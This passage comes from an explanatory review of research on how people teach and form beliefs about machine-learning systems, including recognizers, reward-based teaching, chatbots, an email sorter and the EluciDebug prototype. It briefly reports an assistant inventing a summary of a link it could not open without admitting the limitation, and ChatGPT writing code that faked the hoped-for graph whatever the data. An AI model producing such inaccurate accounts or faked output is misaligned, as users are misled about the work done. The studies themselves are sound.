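Those results come from people who could see where they had already clicked. When the map didn't show earlier clicks, people teaching the nearest-neighbour program didn't do better than random clicking until the seventh map. Seeing the clicks may have helped because they are, in effect, everything a nearest-neighbour program has learned. A decision tree's rules are harder to work out from the clicks, and people teaching the tree gained less from seeing them.

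### Choosing examples for a recognizer

People who train a system on photographs can't see where its borders are wrong, as they could on a coloured map, so they guess which examples it needs from how they themselves recognise things. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, asked 100 online workers to teach a phone to distinguish three similar objects from their homes, such as three spice jars. Each person took 30 photographs of each object, tested the result with 15 more, and then trained it again from scratch. The researchers asked for a recognizer that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and offered a bonus for passing a robustness test. About half of the workers had at most heard of machine learning. Nearly all the others said they had a broad understanding of it, so the group was probably better informed than most users.

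Just as the email filter counted every word as evidence, a recognizer can use anything in the photographs, including the background. After a mistake, one participant suspected that the black stove behind the curry had looked to the model like the black cap of the cumin jar. The protection against this is variety, and most people provided some:

| What the person varied in the first 90 photographs | People out of 100 |
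|---|---|
| How large the object appeared | 65 |
| The viewpoint | 63 |
| The background or place | 39 |
| The lighting | 19 |
| All four | 11 |
| None of them | 23 |

People thought of distance and angle much more often than of background and light. This makes sense if they were picturing the object, because someone looking at a jar hardly notices the worktop. Almost half of the participants (47) varied something for only one or two of their three objects.

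Five of the 23 who varied nothing said afterwards that consistency was important. One had kept the pictures alike "so they looked similar". This would be harmless with a human pupil, who would understand from thirty pictures of a jar that the jar is what they are meant to learn, but thirty nearly identical pictures give the recognizer little more information than one.

People also misunderstood what the model could do. Almost everyone photographed the side with the logo, which was a good choice because labels differ more than jars do. But many assumed that the model would read the words, and one spoke of it recognising cereals "by name". Four also photographed the contents, such as the cinnamon powder along with the cinnamon jar, which would help a learner that already knew what jars are for. The belief about reading was reasonable because apps such as Be My AI do read labels, but this model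 did not, and nothing on the screen indicated that.

People's own tests rarely exposed these problems. Thirty people varied nothing in their test photographs, and the rest generally varied less than they had in training. When Hong and colleagues asked what they would change in the second round, 22 people said they would change nothing. Their recognizers had scored an average of 0.98 out of 1 on their own tests, so they had no obvious reason to change anything. But these tests couldn't show whether the recognizer would work in another room.

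Another 22 people said they would add more variety. Thirteen of them added a new kind, and four made no such change. Across all 100 participants, the only significant difference between the rounds was that fewer people varied the background the second time. Hong and colleagues suspect that people were making their training photographs more like their test photographs, which can raise the score without making the recognizer more robust. The average score stayed at 0.75, but this is a rough measure because everyone tested different objects in different ways. Two rounds may also have been too few for people to learn much. The participants were sighted and paid, and did not need the recognizer themselves, so they had less reason to find its weak points than a blind person who relied on one every day.

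The order of the examples can matter too. Hong's participants handed over their photographs as a set, but Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021), in *How do People Train a Machine?*, had 12 novices teach a sketch recognizer step by step while thinking aloud. People used very different strategies, and the variety of their drawings affected how well the recognizer performed. The order of the drawings mattered most near the beginning, when there were few others to balance each one. Simple changes to a drawing helped people understand what the recognizer was doing, but some properties of the neural network confused them. Someone confused in this way can't easily tell whether a bad result comes from a poorly chosen drawing or from how the network learns.

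### Rewards as messages

An example at least contains what the teacher has in mind, but a reward is only a number, and people tend to mean more by it than the number conveys. This mismatch occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. Some designers have let a person give the rewards, assuming that human praise works like any other reward. Psychologists have often made a similar assumption about people and animals, according to *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017).

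Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested the assumption by having people train a simulated robot in real time. In a later account of this research, *Teachable robots* (2008), Thomaz and Breazeal reported that people used rewards to guide what the robot would do next, as well as to judge what it had just done. Suppose a robot has just turned towards a shelf and the user wants it to pick up a bowl. The user may give a reward then to encourage it, but a standard learner will credit the reward to its last action, turning towards the shelf.

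Even when people reward a past action, they seem to be telling the learner that the action was right, rather than giving it a reward to maximize. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people expect a learner to maximize its total reward or to treat each reward or punishment as a comment on its action. People trained a virtual animal in two experiments, one with isolated actions and one in which the animal learned over time, and both results fitted the second possibility better. The same group stated this conclusion in the title of a later paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019).

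A small example shows how much the difference can matter. A user wants a virtual dog to walk to a door three steps away, where the session ends. The user gives 1 point for every step towards the door and nothing for a step back. A standard reinforcement learner tries to maximize

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second and so on, and γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the possible totals include:

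- Walking straight to the door: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71
- Stepping forward and back for ever: 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26

The loop earns almost twice as much as going to the door, so a dog that learns well by this standard will never arrive. Mild scolding doesn't solve the problem, because the loop still earns about 2.89 points if each step back loses half a point. Going to the door is clearly better only when the penalty for a step back is about as large as the reward for a step forward. With a penalty of one point, the loop earns just 0.53.

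The user meant the praise as "yes, this way" and would not expect the dog to go back and collect it again. A learner that took each reward as a comment on the action would conclude that stepping forward is right on every square, and would reach the door. But the user sees only a dog pacing back and forth. A natural response is to praise the forward steps more warmly, which increases the loop's advantage over the walk to the door. At 2 points a step, the loop is worth about 10.5 and the walk 5.42. Real users might well lose patience and stop praising, which would break the loop, but they still might not realise that their praise had caused it.

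How people picture a system also affects what they try to teach it. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment by Kim and Lim in which people tried to teach new behaviour to a personal assistant while a hidden person simulated its responses. Some thought of the assistant in technical terms and others in social terms, and this strongly influenced what they taught it and how.

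### Beliefs about systems that converse

People can tell even less about what a system can do from a chat window than from a camera app, so they bring very different expectations to a chatbot. In a 2025 study, Vanderlyn and colleagues examined these expectations with an agent that adapts to its users. Their 63 participants looked up rules about business travel, such as how much they could claim for a trip to France. Beforehand, one person planned to write "much like asking a real person", another to use key terms and another to treat the chatbot as a search engine. Participants also disagreed about whether it would ask them questions before answering.

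Each participant then used one of three systems. One answered any question immediately. Another asked a fixed script of questions, however the user had phrased the request. The third, an adaptive agent, used the wording of the request to decide which of those questions to ask. Users of the adaptive agent found what they needed in 77% of conversations, compared with 57% for immediate answers and 44% for the script.

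People's expectations affected these results, especially when the system didn't match them. People who expected a long exchange were less successful with the system that answered immediately. With the scripted system, people who expected to ask a vague question and let the chatbot narrow it down did better than those who thought they had to be specific. The researchers tested eight expectations against five outcomes for three systems, so a few of their significant results are probably due to chance, but the effects of a mismatch fit a clear pattern.

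The system that gave immediate answers changed people's beliefs most. Its users became much less inclined to think a chatbot would clarify a vague question or hold a longer conversation. Users of the adaptive agent changed their minds on only two of the eight points, both in its favour. They came to expect more personal answers and were less inclined to think every question had to be specific.

Vanderlyn and colleagues see this stability as a success, and it is one for users who just want to know about taxi fares. But an agent that adjusts to each person's way of asking gives that person fewer chances to discover a false belief about it, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand the system. Two users with opposite beliefs about how to phrase a question could both go away satisfied. The agent had learned beforehand from other questions and nobody in the study was training it,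 so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people also try to correct such a system.

People may not settle on one picture of a system, even with longer use. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students, all but one of whom used language models. Twenty switched between describing the model as a tool and treating it as something like a person. One student called it "just a mathematical framework" whose words come from probabilities and deserve no trust, but also referred to it as "he", thanked it and felt a need to respect it.

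Viana and colleagues argue that people switch because both views are useful. Thinking of the model as a tool keeps expectations low, and treating it as a person makes it easier to tolerate repeatedly correcting the same error. They see this as evidence against the idea that users gradually refine a single mental model. The office workers in the 2007 study kept the same theory for weeks, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tullio and colleagues asked people every week to explain a mechanism, whereas Viana and colleagues also considered how people talked to the model and felt about it. The student who called the model "he" never stopped believing that it worked on probabilities. A single one-hour interview also can't show whether someone's underlying theory changes from month to month.

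Some students did learn from experience. The one who thanked the model had asked for a recipe using only the ingredients in the kitchen, and the model had added others three times in a row. The student then wrote more specific requests and eventually "got the hang of it". This functional knowledge came from trying different wordings and didn't require a theory of why the model added ingredients.

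Another student had relied on ChatGPT for most statistical programming until a graph stayed the same whatever data went in. The code contained a function that generated the output the student had hoped to see. After this and another failure, the student went back to documentation and web searches, and used ChatGPT only as a last resort. An error like this is harder to explain away than a wrong colour on a door. The student discovered it only by trying different data, which someone happy with the first graph would have had no reason to do.

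## Expecting the system to have learned more than it did

Few users run the kind of test that exposed the student's broken graph, so they can overestimate a system for a long time without finding out. They can do so in at least three ways. Suppose someone tells a chat assistant that it misread the date on a Spanish invoice:

- The user may think the assistant learned something when nothing changed beyond that chat.
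- The correction may have had a lasting effect, but a narrower one than the user thinks. The user expects the assistant to read every Spanish date correctly from now on, and it has only stored a note about one supplier.
- The user may watch the assistant read a dozen invoices well and conclude that it can also work out the tax.

To test whether people believe a system learned something when it didn't, researchers can leave the system unchanged and ask people what they expect of it.

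### An email sorter that never changed

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) did this in two online experiments with 180 people each, reported in *No Explainability without Accountability*. Participants imagined they had to sort their boss's inbox and were deciding whether a program would help. The program labelled 20 emails as about hockey or baseball. It used naive Bayes, the same word-counting method as the filter that sorted work and family emails. For the first experiment, the researchers trained it on only 16 emails. It correctly labelled 76.5% of a large test set and 15 of the 20 emails that participants saw. Nearly three-quarters of the participants said they knew little or nothing about machine learning.

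Half of the participants saw an explanation with each email, in which the program highlighted the three words that had influenced it most. The researchers also varied the feedback. A third of the participants confirmed or corrected each label, a third named three words that the program should look for and the sport they indicated, and a third gave no feedback. Combining the explanation and feedback conditions made six groups of about 30 people.

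The researchers told those who gave feedback that the program would use it only after the twentieth email, but the program never used it. Everyone then predicted how the program would label four more emails. Two were repeats from the first 20, including one the program had mislabeled, and two were new but resembled earlier emails. The table shows the share of people who expected the program to label the mislabeled email correctly the second time.

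| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Explanation | 43% | 86% | 73% |

Overall, 82% of the people who had given feedback expected the program to get the email right, as did 53% of those who had given none. Of the 60 people without feedback, 17 wrote that the program would learn from its own mistakes. One expected it to "take what it did wrong, learn from it, and apply it". Only 13% of the 60 correctly explained that the program would not change because it had nothing to learn from.

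Smith-Renner and colleagues predicted that explanations would raise users' expectations, because people who can explain a mistake usually learn from it. They found no such effect. In the groups without feedback, fewer people expected a correct label if they had seen explanations, but the difference was about six people and could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment used a better program, trained on 200 emails, which got 94.4% of the test set and 18 of the 20 emails right. People again expected it to improve. One participant thought "these sorts of things just get better at what they do". After both experiments, the researchers retrained the program with each person's labels, or adjusted its word weights to match each person's suggestions, and measured the average accuracy on the test set.

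| | Before feedback | With labels | With words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Second experiment | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

So feedback would have helped the weak program a good deal and the strong one very little, but people expected nearly the same improvement from both. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change, the average expectation was 5.2 for the weak program and 5.0 for the strong one.

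Participants who could give feedback to the weak program were also less frustrated and trusted it more, although they had not yet seen any result. Explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, probably because they showed how poor the program's reasons were. Of the words that participants suggested, 77% were not among the three that the program relied on most for that email. Participants were therefore most frustrated when they saw the program's bad reasons but could not respond.

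With the better program, average frustration fell from 3.9 to 2.6 out of 7 and average trust rose from 4.1 to 5.1. Neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. People who had to suggest words without seeing the program's own words, however, trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the system needs it or how best to help.

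### How much of the expectation was mistaken

The 82% figure is not a measure of error. These people had reason to expect the program to improve, since they had spent about 20 minutes on the task and had been told that it would use their feedback, which would indeed have made it more accurate. The paper does not report whether the updated program got the repeated email right. It may well have done so for people who corrected labels, because their feedback included the correct label for that email.

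The expectation was clearly mistaken only in the groups without feedback, and even there, 53% is an uncertain estimate. With two possible labels, someone who guessed would choose the correct one half the time. Someone who remembered the program's earlier mistake and thought nothing had changed would predict the same mistake again, so a result near 50% suggests that many people expected a change. But someone who had forgotten the earlier label could reasonably have predicted the correct one, since the program was usually right.

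The written reasons are better evidence, because people had to come up with them. By that measure, 28% of those without feedback believed that the program would teach itself. Even this may be too high. The question asked how well the program would do on another set of emails, with answers from "much worse" to "much better", and this wording could have suggested change to people who had not considered it. The 13% who said the program had nothing to learn from may be an underestimate, since others may have known this but written something else.

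The study's design may also have misled people. To check that participants knew the two sports, the researchers asked everyone, including those in the groups without feedback, for the correct label of every email. They said that these answers were for the researchers and not for the program, but someone who had just entered 20 correct labels might still have assumed that the program would use them. That person would expect the program to improve because they were wrong about where the labels went, not because they believed that programs improve by themselves.

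Real users make a similar mistake when they give a system material that it can't read. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* examined chats from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that had no internet access. In 221 of the conversations, users sent links or otherwise treated the assistant as if it could read the web. One user told it to "read these links carefully and learn from them". In about three quarters of these conversations, the assistant never said outright that there was something it couldn't do. In one of these, it listed "key points" from a linked page, but the page described a different method.

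Of the users who made this mistake, 18% repeated it in another conversation. None of the 62 who asked for a picture or other non-text output did. This may be because a missing picture is obvious, while an invented summary looks much like a real one. People who didn't get their picture may also have stopped using the service, and some users may just have been testing it. Many current assistants can open links, so the same request may now work in one product and fail in another.

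### Expecting one correction to fix many cases

In their predictions, Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants also made little distinction between the email the program had got wrong and a new one that resembled it. The test results suggest this was too optimistic. Adding a person's labels cut the weak program's error rate from 23.5% to 16.4%, removing about three in ten of its errors. Suggested words removed about four in ten. The program was probably more likely to correct an error on an email that resembled one in the feedback, but the paper doesn't give a figure for this.

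Participants almost never expected feedback to make the program worse. They predicted only four times, always for the new emails, that the program would now fail on a kind of email it had previously got right. Yet a correction can easily have this effect in a word-counting filter, as the "Friday" example showed. One participant in the second experiment did recognise this, writing that "simply telling it that it was wrong may make it less accurate".

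People make the same assumption about other tools. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* cites work by Jayagopal and colleagues on program synthesizers, which generate code from a user's description or examples. The users in that work had a "monotonicity belief", meaning they thought more information would always improve the result.

This expectation also appears among people who build models for their own use. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 14 such people and 10 machine learning consultants, some of whom the non-experts had hired, and a survey of another 98 non-experts. Their projects included sorting bug reports, answering questions about company policy and monitoring the health of plants. When a model did badly, most knew only to add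 more data. None had ever removed or simplified any of a model's inputs to improve it.

A consultant in the study complained that clients "just expect a white list of examples improves model performance", meaning that clients supplied examples of what the model should find but none of what it should ignore. Someone who trains a model to recognise complaints using only complaints includes nothing in the training examples to separate them from thank-you notes. C3PO, the method for limiting how widely a model applies a request, also depended on examples of where the request did not apply.

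Nearly all the non-experts judged their models only by the percentage of correct answers, and some put a model into use once this percentage "looked good". None of them mentioned overfitting, which occurs when a model fits the details of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The consultants constantly worried about new data, and they watched a model's performance for weeks after putting it into use.

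A high percentage can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well a model will work in a new setting. One of the non-experts, a software developer, recorded the sounds in his home and trained a model to recognise events such as the microwave finishing. The model worked well only in his home, but that was all he needed, so the percentage was a good enough guide for him. If he had given the model to a friend with a different microwave, the percentage would have been almost useless for predicting how well it would work there. The people who photographed spice jars had the same problem with their own tests.

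Yang and colleagues counted people as non-experts if they had no degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence. Most were trained software engineers, so they were probably better prepared than most people who now correct a chatbot. However, someone may know about overfitting without mentioning it in an interview. The researchers also recruited participants through machine learning services, mailing lists and hobby forums, which may have left out people who tried to build a model and gave up.

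The non-experts in the interviews had no doubts about their models and trusted the results more than their consultants did. According to the consultants, clients trusted a model more when they had helped build it. This is understandable because they had seen it improve, but usually only on examples they had chosen.

### Judging one ability by another

The developer with the microwave at least used his model for the task he had tested. People use chat assistants for so many tasks that they have to guess how well most of them will go. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this guess. Their term for it is the human generalization function, which they write as

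b(x | x′, f)

This is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to another question, x′. The effect of seeing that answer is the difference from the person's earlier belief:

change = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

For example, someone might give a model a 60% chance of answering a physics question correctly, then raise the estimate to 75% after seeing it solve an algebra problem, a change of 0.15. Seeing it answer a question about a television comedy instead would probably not change the estimate.

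Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgments in an online survey, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests. The tasks ranged from law and chemistry to keeping track of players who swap positions in a football match. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs where they would. The model predicted an average 46% chance that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which also suggests that people react more to failure.

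A more capable model can do worse in practice if people trust it with the wrong questions. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both answer all arithmetic questions correctly, and the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The user correctly sees that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, but concludes from the stronger model's successes that it can do all mathematics, and so trusts it with single-variable calculus too.

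| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy on the user's questions | 100% | 67% |
| Accuracy on a fixed test of all 300 | 33% | 67% |

Whether the user is worse off with the stronger model depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer earns the user 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the weaker model earns 100 points and the stronger one 200 − 100c. The weaker model is better whenever c is more than 1. If c is 3, the stronger model leaves the user at −100. But a user who knew about the gap in the stronger model's abilities would get 200 right answers from it and no wrong ones, so the loss comes entirely from the user's false belief.

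Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal of this kind is possible for any two models where one can answer everything the other can, unless a model gets everything right or everything wrong. To find out how often it happens, they used the survey to estimate what people would probably believe after seeing one answer, then compared eight real models with those beliefs. GPT-4 matched the beliefs best for a user who would rely on any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, but worst for a user who required 99%.

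However, the scores for the cautious user were very close, ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best, a small model called Alpaca. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. The scores imply that people would have given each of the eight models a slightly over 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to get wrong. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 misled people more than the others did, but stronger evidence that people anticipated its mistakes no better than those of much less capable models.

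The survey was also about hypothetical models whose answers people read, not models they had trained or corrected. A user who has spent a week correcting an assistant's letters has seen many more of its answers, but may also overestimate how much of its ability comes from those corrections. The survey doesn't show which effect matters more.

### Why success on hard tasks misleads people

People who can do hard calculus can nearly always do easy calculus. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume the same of AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to a group of people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found hard. Other participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on them. They also raised their expectations more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved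 an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

Practice didn't reliably correct this assumption. In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The researchers had selected the problems so that people did better on the easy ones (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best plan was to use the AI only for the hard problems. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both kinds when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but it suggests that a human-like manner encourages people to judge a system as they would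 a person.

The same habit can make people underestimate a system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy, and others were mistakes no person would make. After the less human mistakes, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human ones.

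People also use themselves as a guide to what an AI will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

A language model's performance can differ from what people expect even within a single topic. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes "potemkin understanding", a term from Mancoridis and colleagues for cases in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for a person who understood it. For example, a model might define metaphor correctly but be poor at recognising metaphors in a text. A user who gets a good definition has no obvious reason to check whether the model can also recognise metaphors.

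### Carrying expectations between tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked the beliefs of people moving from one task to another with the same assistant. The 240 participants checked grammar, planned a day of travel and answered questions about pictures, in varying order. In each of ten rounds per task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant do it, then saw the correct answer. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

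People carried part of their belief about the assistant's accuracy from one task into the next. When someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. A person who finished the picture questions estimating 90% accuracy would start the grammar task with an estimate about 12 points higher than a similar person who had finished at 50%.

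Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were using the same assistant, and a system that does one thing well is often good at others too. A user who ignored all earlier experience would have to judge the assistant afresh on every new task. The carry-over misled people in this experiment because the researchers had set the three accuracies separately, but participants had no way of knowing that.

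A wrong starting estimate matters less if people correct it quickly, but the participants were slow to do so. Before each task, the researchers asked participants how much a single right or wrong answer would change their estimate, and used this to calculate how fast it should change. Suppose someone starts at 80% and is as sure of it as if they had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. After another wrong answer, the estimate should fall to 8/11, or about 73%. Participants typically moved only about half as far, here to about 76%, even though they saw the correct answer every time, which users of real assistants often don't.

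Participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire started each task with slightly higher expectations of the assistant. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had earlier found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that people who overestimate an AI put in less effort and check less of its work, which also makes them less likely to discover that they have overestimated it.

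None of these experiments used the latest models. Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 and older or smaller models, Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5, and Biswas and colleagues wrote a script. Current models fail on different questions, so the size of the mismatch has probably changed. People's habits of judgment may have changed less, since they appeared with several quite different systems, but researchers would have to repeat the surveys to find out.

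Users could also ask the model what it can do, though its answer may be no more reliable than their own guess. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated their ability to solve tasks and remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some Claude models became much less so. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, to choose mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling and to estimate each chance. The estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. Users might therefore learn more by asking a model which of several tasks it is most likely to get right than by asking for its chance of success on one.

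## Explanations that let users inspect and correct what was learned

A model's description of its own abilities is just more text, and editing that text would not change the model. Some systems instead display the reasons behind a decision in a form that the user can edit. With the filter that sorted emails into "work" and "family", one cycle might go like this:

1. The filter puts an email about a family gathering in "work" and highlights "meeting", the word that decided it.
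2. The user lowers the weight of "meeting" for "work", or adds "snacks" as a sign of "family".
3. The filter recalculates its label for every email.
4. The screen marks each email whose label has changed.

If an email sorter marks the emails it sorts differently after a correction, the user can see how the correction generalized. The sorter that Smith-Renner and colleagues tested never showed these changes, so its users could only guess how their corrections had affected other emails.

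Reasons can take several forms, and each leaves something out.

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word highlights | The words that most affected one decision | Weaker words, and what the same words do in other messages |
| Feature weights | How strongly each input counts, and for which answer | Often how inputs combine, and how likely each answer was to begin with |
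| Heat map | Which parts of a picture affected the answer | What it was about those parts that mattered, such as colour or shape |
| Examples | Similar or typical cases | Which of their shared properties the system used |

The examples a program shows also affect what people conclude about it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues with a program that recognised sketches. Seeing typical drawings of the intended object improved people's understanding of the program and raised their opinion of its abilities. Seeing similar drawings of other objects did not always raise their opinion, possibly because these drawings exposed the program's limits. Drawings of other objects may therefore be more useful to someone who has to correct the program.

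### EluciDebug

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, call this cycle explanatory debugging. They built a prototype, EluciDebug, that looked like an email program and sorted messages into two folders with naive Bayes. It followed seven principles:

- **Be sound.** The display describes the calculation that the filter really performs. The size of each word in a word cloud depends on how much likelier the word is in one folder than in the other.
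- **Be complete.** Users can see every word the filter uses, the effect of folder size and the filter's confidence in each prediction.
- **Don't overwhelm.** The filter starts with only ten words, because going up to 50 had not made it more accurate in the researchers' tests.
- **Be actionable.** Users change a word's importance by dragging its bar in the same chart that explains it.
- **Be reversible.** An undo button takes back any number of edits.
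- **Always honour feedback.** An edit keeps its force as the filter learns from more messages.
- **Show small changes.** Arrows mark every number that has gone up or down, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed.

Honouring feedback took some extra mathematics. EluciDebug calculates word probabilities as the "work" and "family" filter did, but instead of always adding 1 to a word's count, it adds an adjustable number, p:

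P(word | folder) = (F + p) / (sum of F over all words + sum of p over all words)

where F is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages. When a user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug raises p for that word in that folder. As the "Friday" example showed, this also affects the folder's other words slightly.

A fixed p would also have less effect as the word's count, F, grew. Suppose "ice" has occurred 3 times in the hockey folder and a user's edit sets p to 6, which triples the count to 9. Once the word has occurred 30 times, a p of 6 would increase the count by only a fifth. EluciDebug therefore recalculates p to keep its ratio to F constant, which here raises p to 60. Mistaken edits also keep their effect, which makes the undo button more important.

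To test the prototype, the researchers recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that showed no explanations and only let them label messages. Both versions started with five messages about hockey and five about baseball, plus 1,185 unsorted ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

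The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score combines how many of the messages the filter put in a folder belong there and how many of the messages that belong there it found.

| Average per person | Labels only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Accuracy of the filter people used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when retrained on all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
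| Understanding score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

EluciDebug users added about 35 words, removed 8 and adjusted 18. Each of their actions improved the filter about twice as much as an action in the other group, so editing words was more useful when users had only a few minutes or a few messages.

The advantage in final accuracy is less convincing. The labels-only filter used only ten words, reselected after each new label, whereas EluciDebug users could add as many as they liked. When the researchers retrained both groups' filters on every word in the labelled messages, as ordinary spam filters often do, the labels-only group's filters were more accurate. That comparison ignored the EluciDebug users' word edits, but it suggests that the editing tools distracted people from labelling, a simpler method that would have worked better. Three EluciDebug users labelled nothing, while everyone in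 the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

The understanding test used new topics, swimming and tennis. Participants saw the three short messages that a filter had supposedly learned from, then predicted how it would sort 12 more and explained why. The researchers graded only the explanations. Both groups did well when an obvious word decided the answer (7.3 out of 8 with EluciDebug and 6.7 without). They differed much more on words with no natural link to the topic, which mattered only because they happened to occur in the training messages (6.8 with EluciDebug and 2.8 without). Noticing such words is a large part of understanding a word-counting filter, because it doesn't take the meaning of words into account.

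However, EluciDebug users could see a chart of the important words during the test, and the others could not. The 52% higher score therefore shows that people could read and apply the explanation, but not how much they would have remembered without it. Understanding correlated weakly with the accuracy of people's filters (.28). Kulesza and colleagues calculated this correlation across both groups, so it may partly reflect one group scoring higher on both measures.

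Hardly anyone understood the effect of folder size. A filter trained on more hockey than baseball messages gives hockey a higher starting probability, before counting any words in a new message. EluciDebug showed this in a bar chart beneath the word cloud, but its users averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it, and most people in both groups got none right.

### The whole truth or nothing but the truth

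The principles about soundness and completeness came from the 2013 music study. Its recommender first found the 15 people, out of 200,000 listeners, whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and took artists from their listening histories. It then combined the votes of 100 decision trees to predict which songs by those artists the participant would like. Participants listened to the recommended songs while reading explanations on paper.

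Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness by changing how the sheets explained the vote. The soundest version showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound version showed one tree that imitated the vote, and the least sound showed a tree with a single question, such as how loud the song was. They varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or all 15 of the similar listeners, and by including or leaving out the recommender's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process.

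People shown explanations that were both sound and complete had three of the four best mental models. Those shown sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst, as did most of those shown explanations of medium soundness and completeness, which the researchers had expected to be the best compromise. On average, people shown the most complete explanations named more of the song features that the recommender used (5.5 against 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3).

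Completeness probably helped because it showed people how the recommender's parts fitted together. People mostly talked about features, such as tempo, and rarely about the process. Some treated one feature as the only reason a song was recommended. Half of those who consulted the flow chart described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Extra information did not always help, though. Only two people mentioned the recommender's confidence, once each.

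The sheet with the real trees was completely sound but hard to read. People who had it kept going back to it, and they looked at the flow chart about half as often as those with the simplest version (0.8 times against 1.4). They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often. A completely accurate account of one step may therefore have kept them from learning about the other steps.

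Oversimplifying damaged trust. The people whose sheets reduced the vote to one question gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them complained, "It says loudness again", and couldn't see why the recommender ignored everything else. The suspicion was right, since the real trees did use other features. These people also rated their explanations as incomplete, even though they had the flow chart and all 15 listeners. They seem to have doubted the rest after noticing that one part was too simple.

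Each group had only four or five people, so these are patterns to look for in larger studies rather than measured effects. Even a complete explanation did not prevent false beliefs. Every participant had a full list of the recommender's inputs, but each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the lyrics or the singer's tone of voice.

### Feeling that one understands

People can also overestimate what they have learned from an accurate explanation. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, a term Rozenblit and Keil introduced in 2002. They found that people became less confident in their knowledge of everyday devices once they had to explain how the devices worked.

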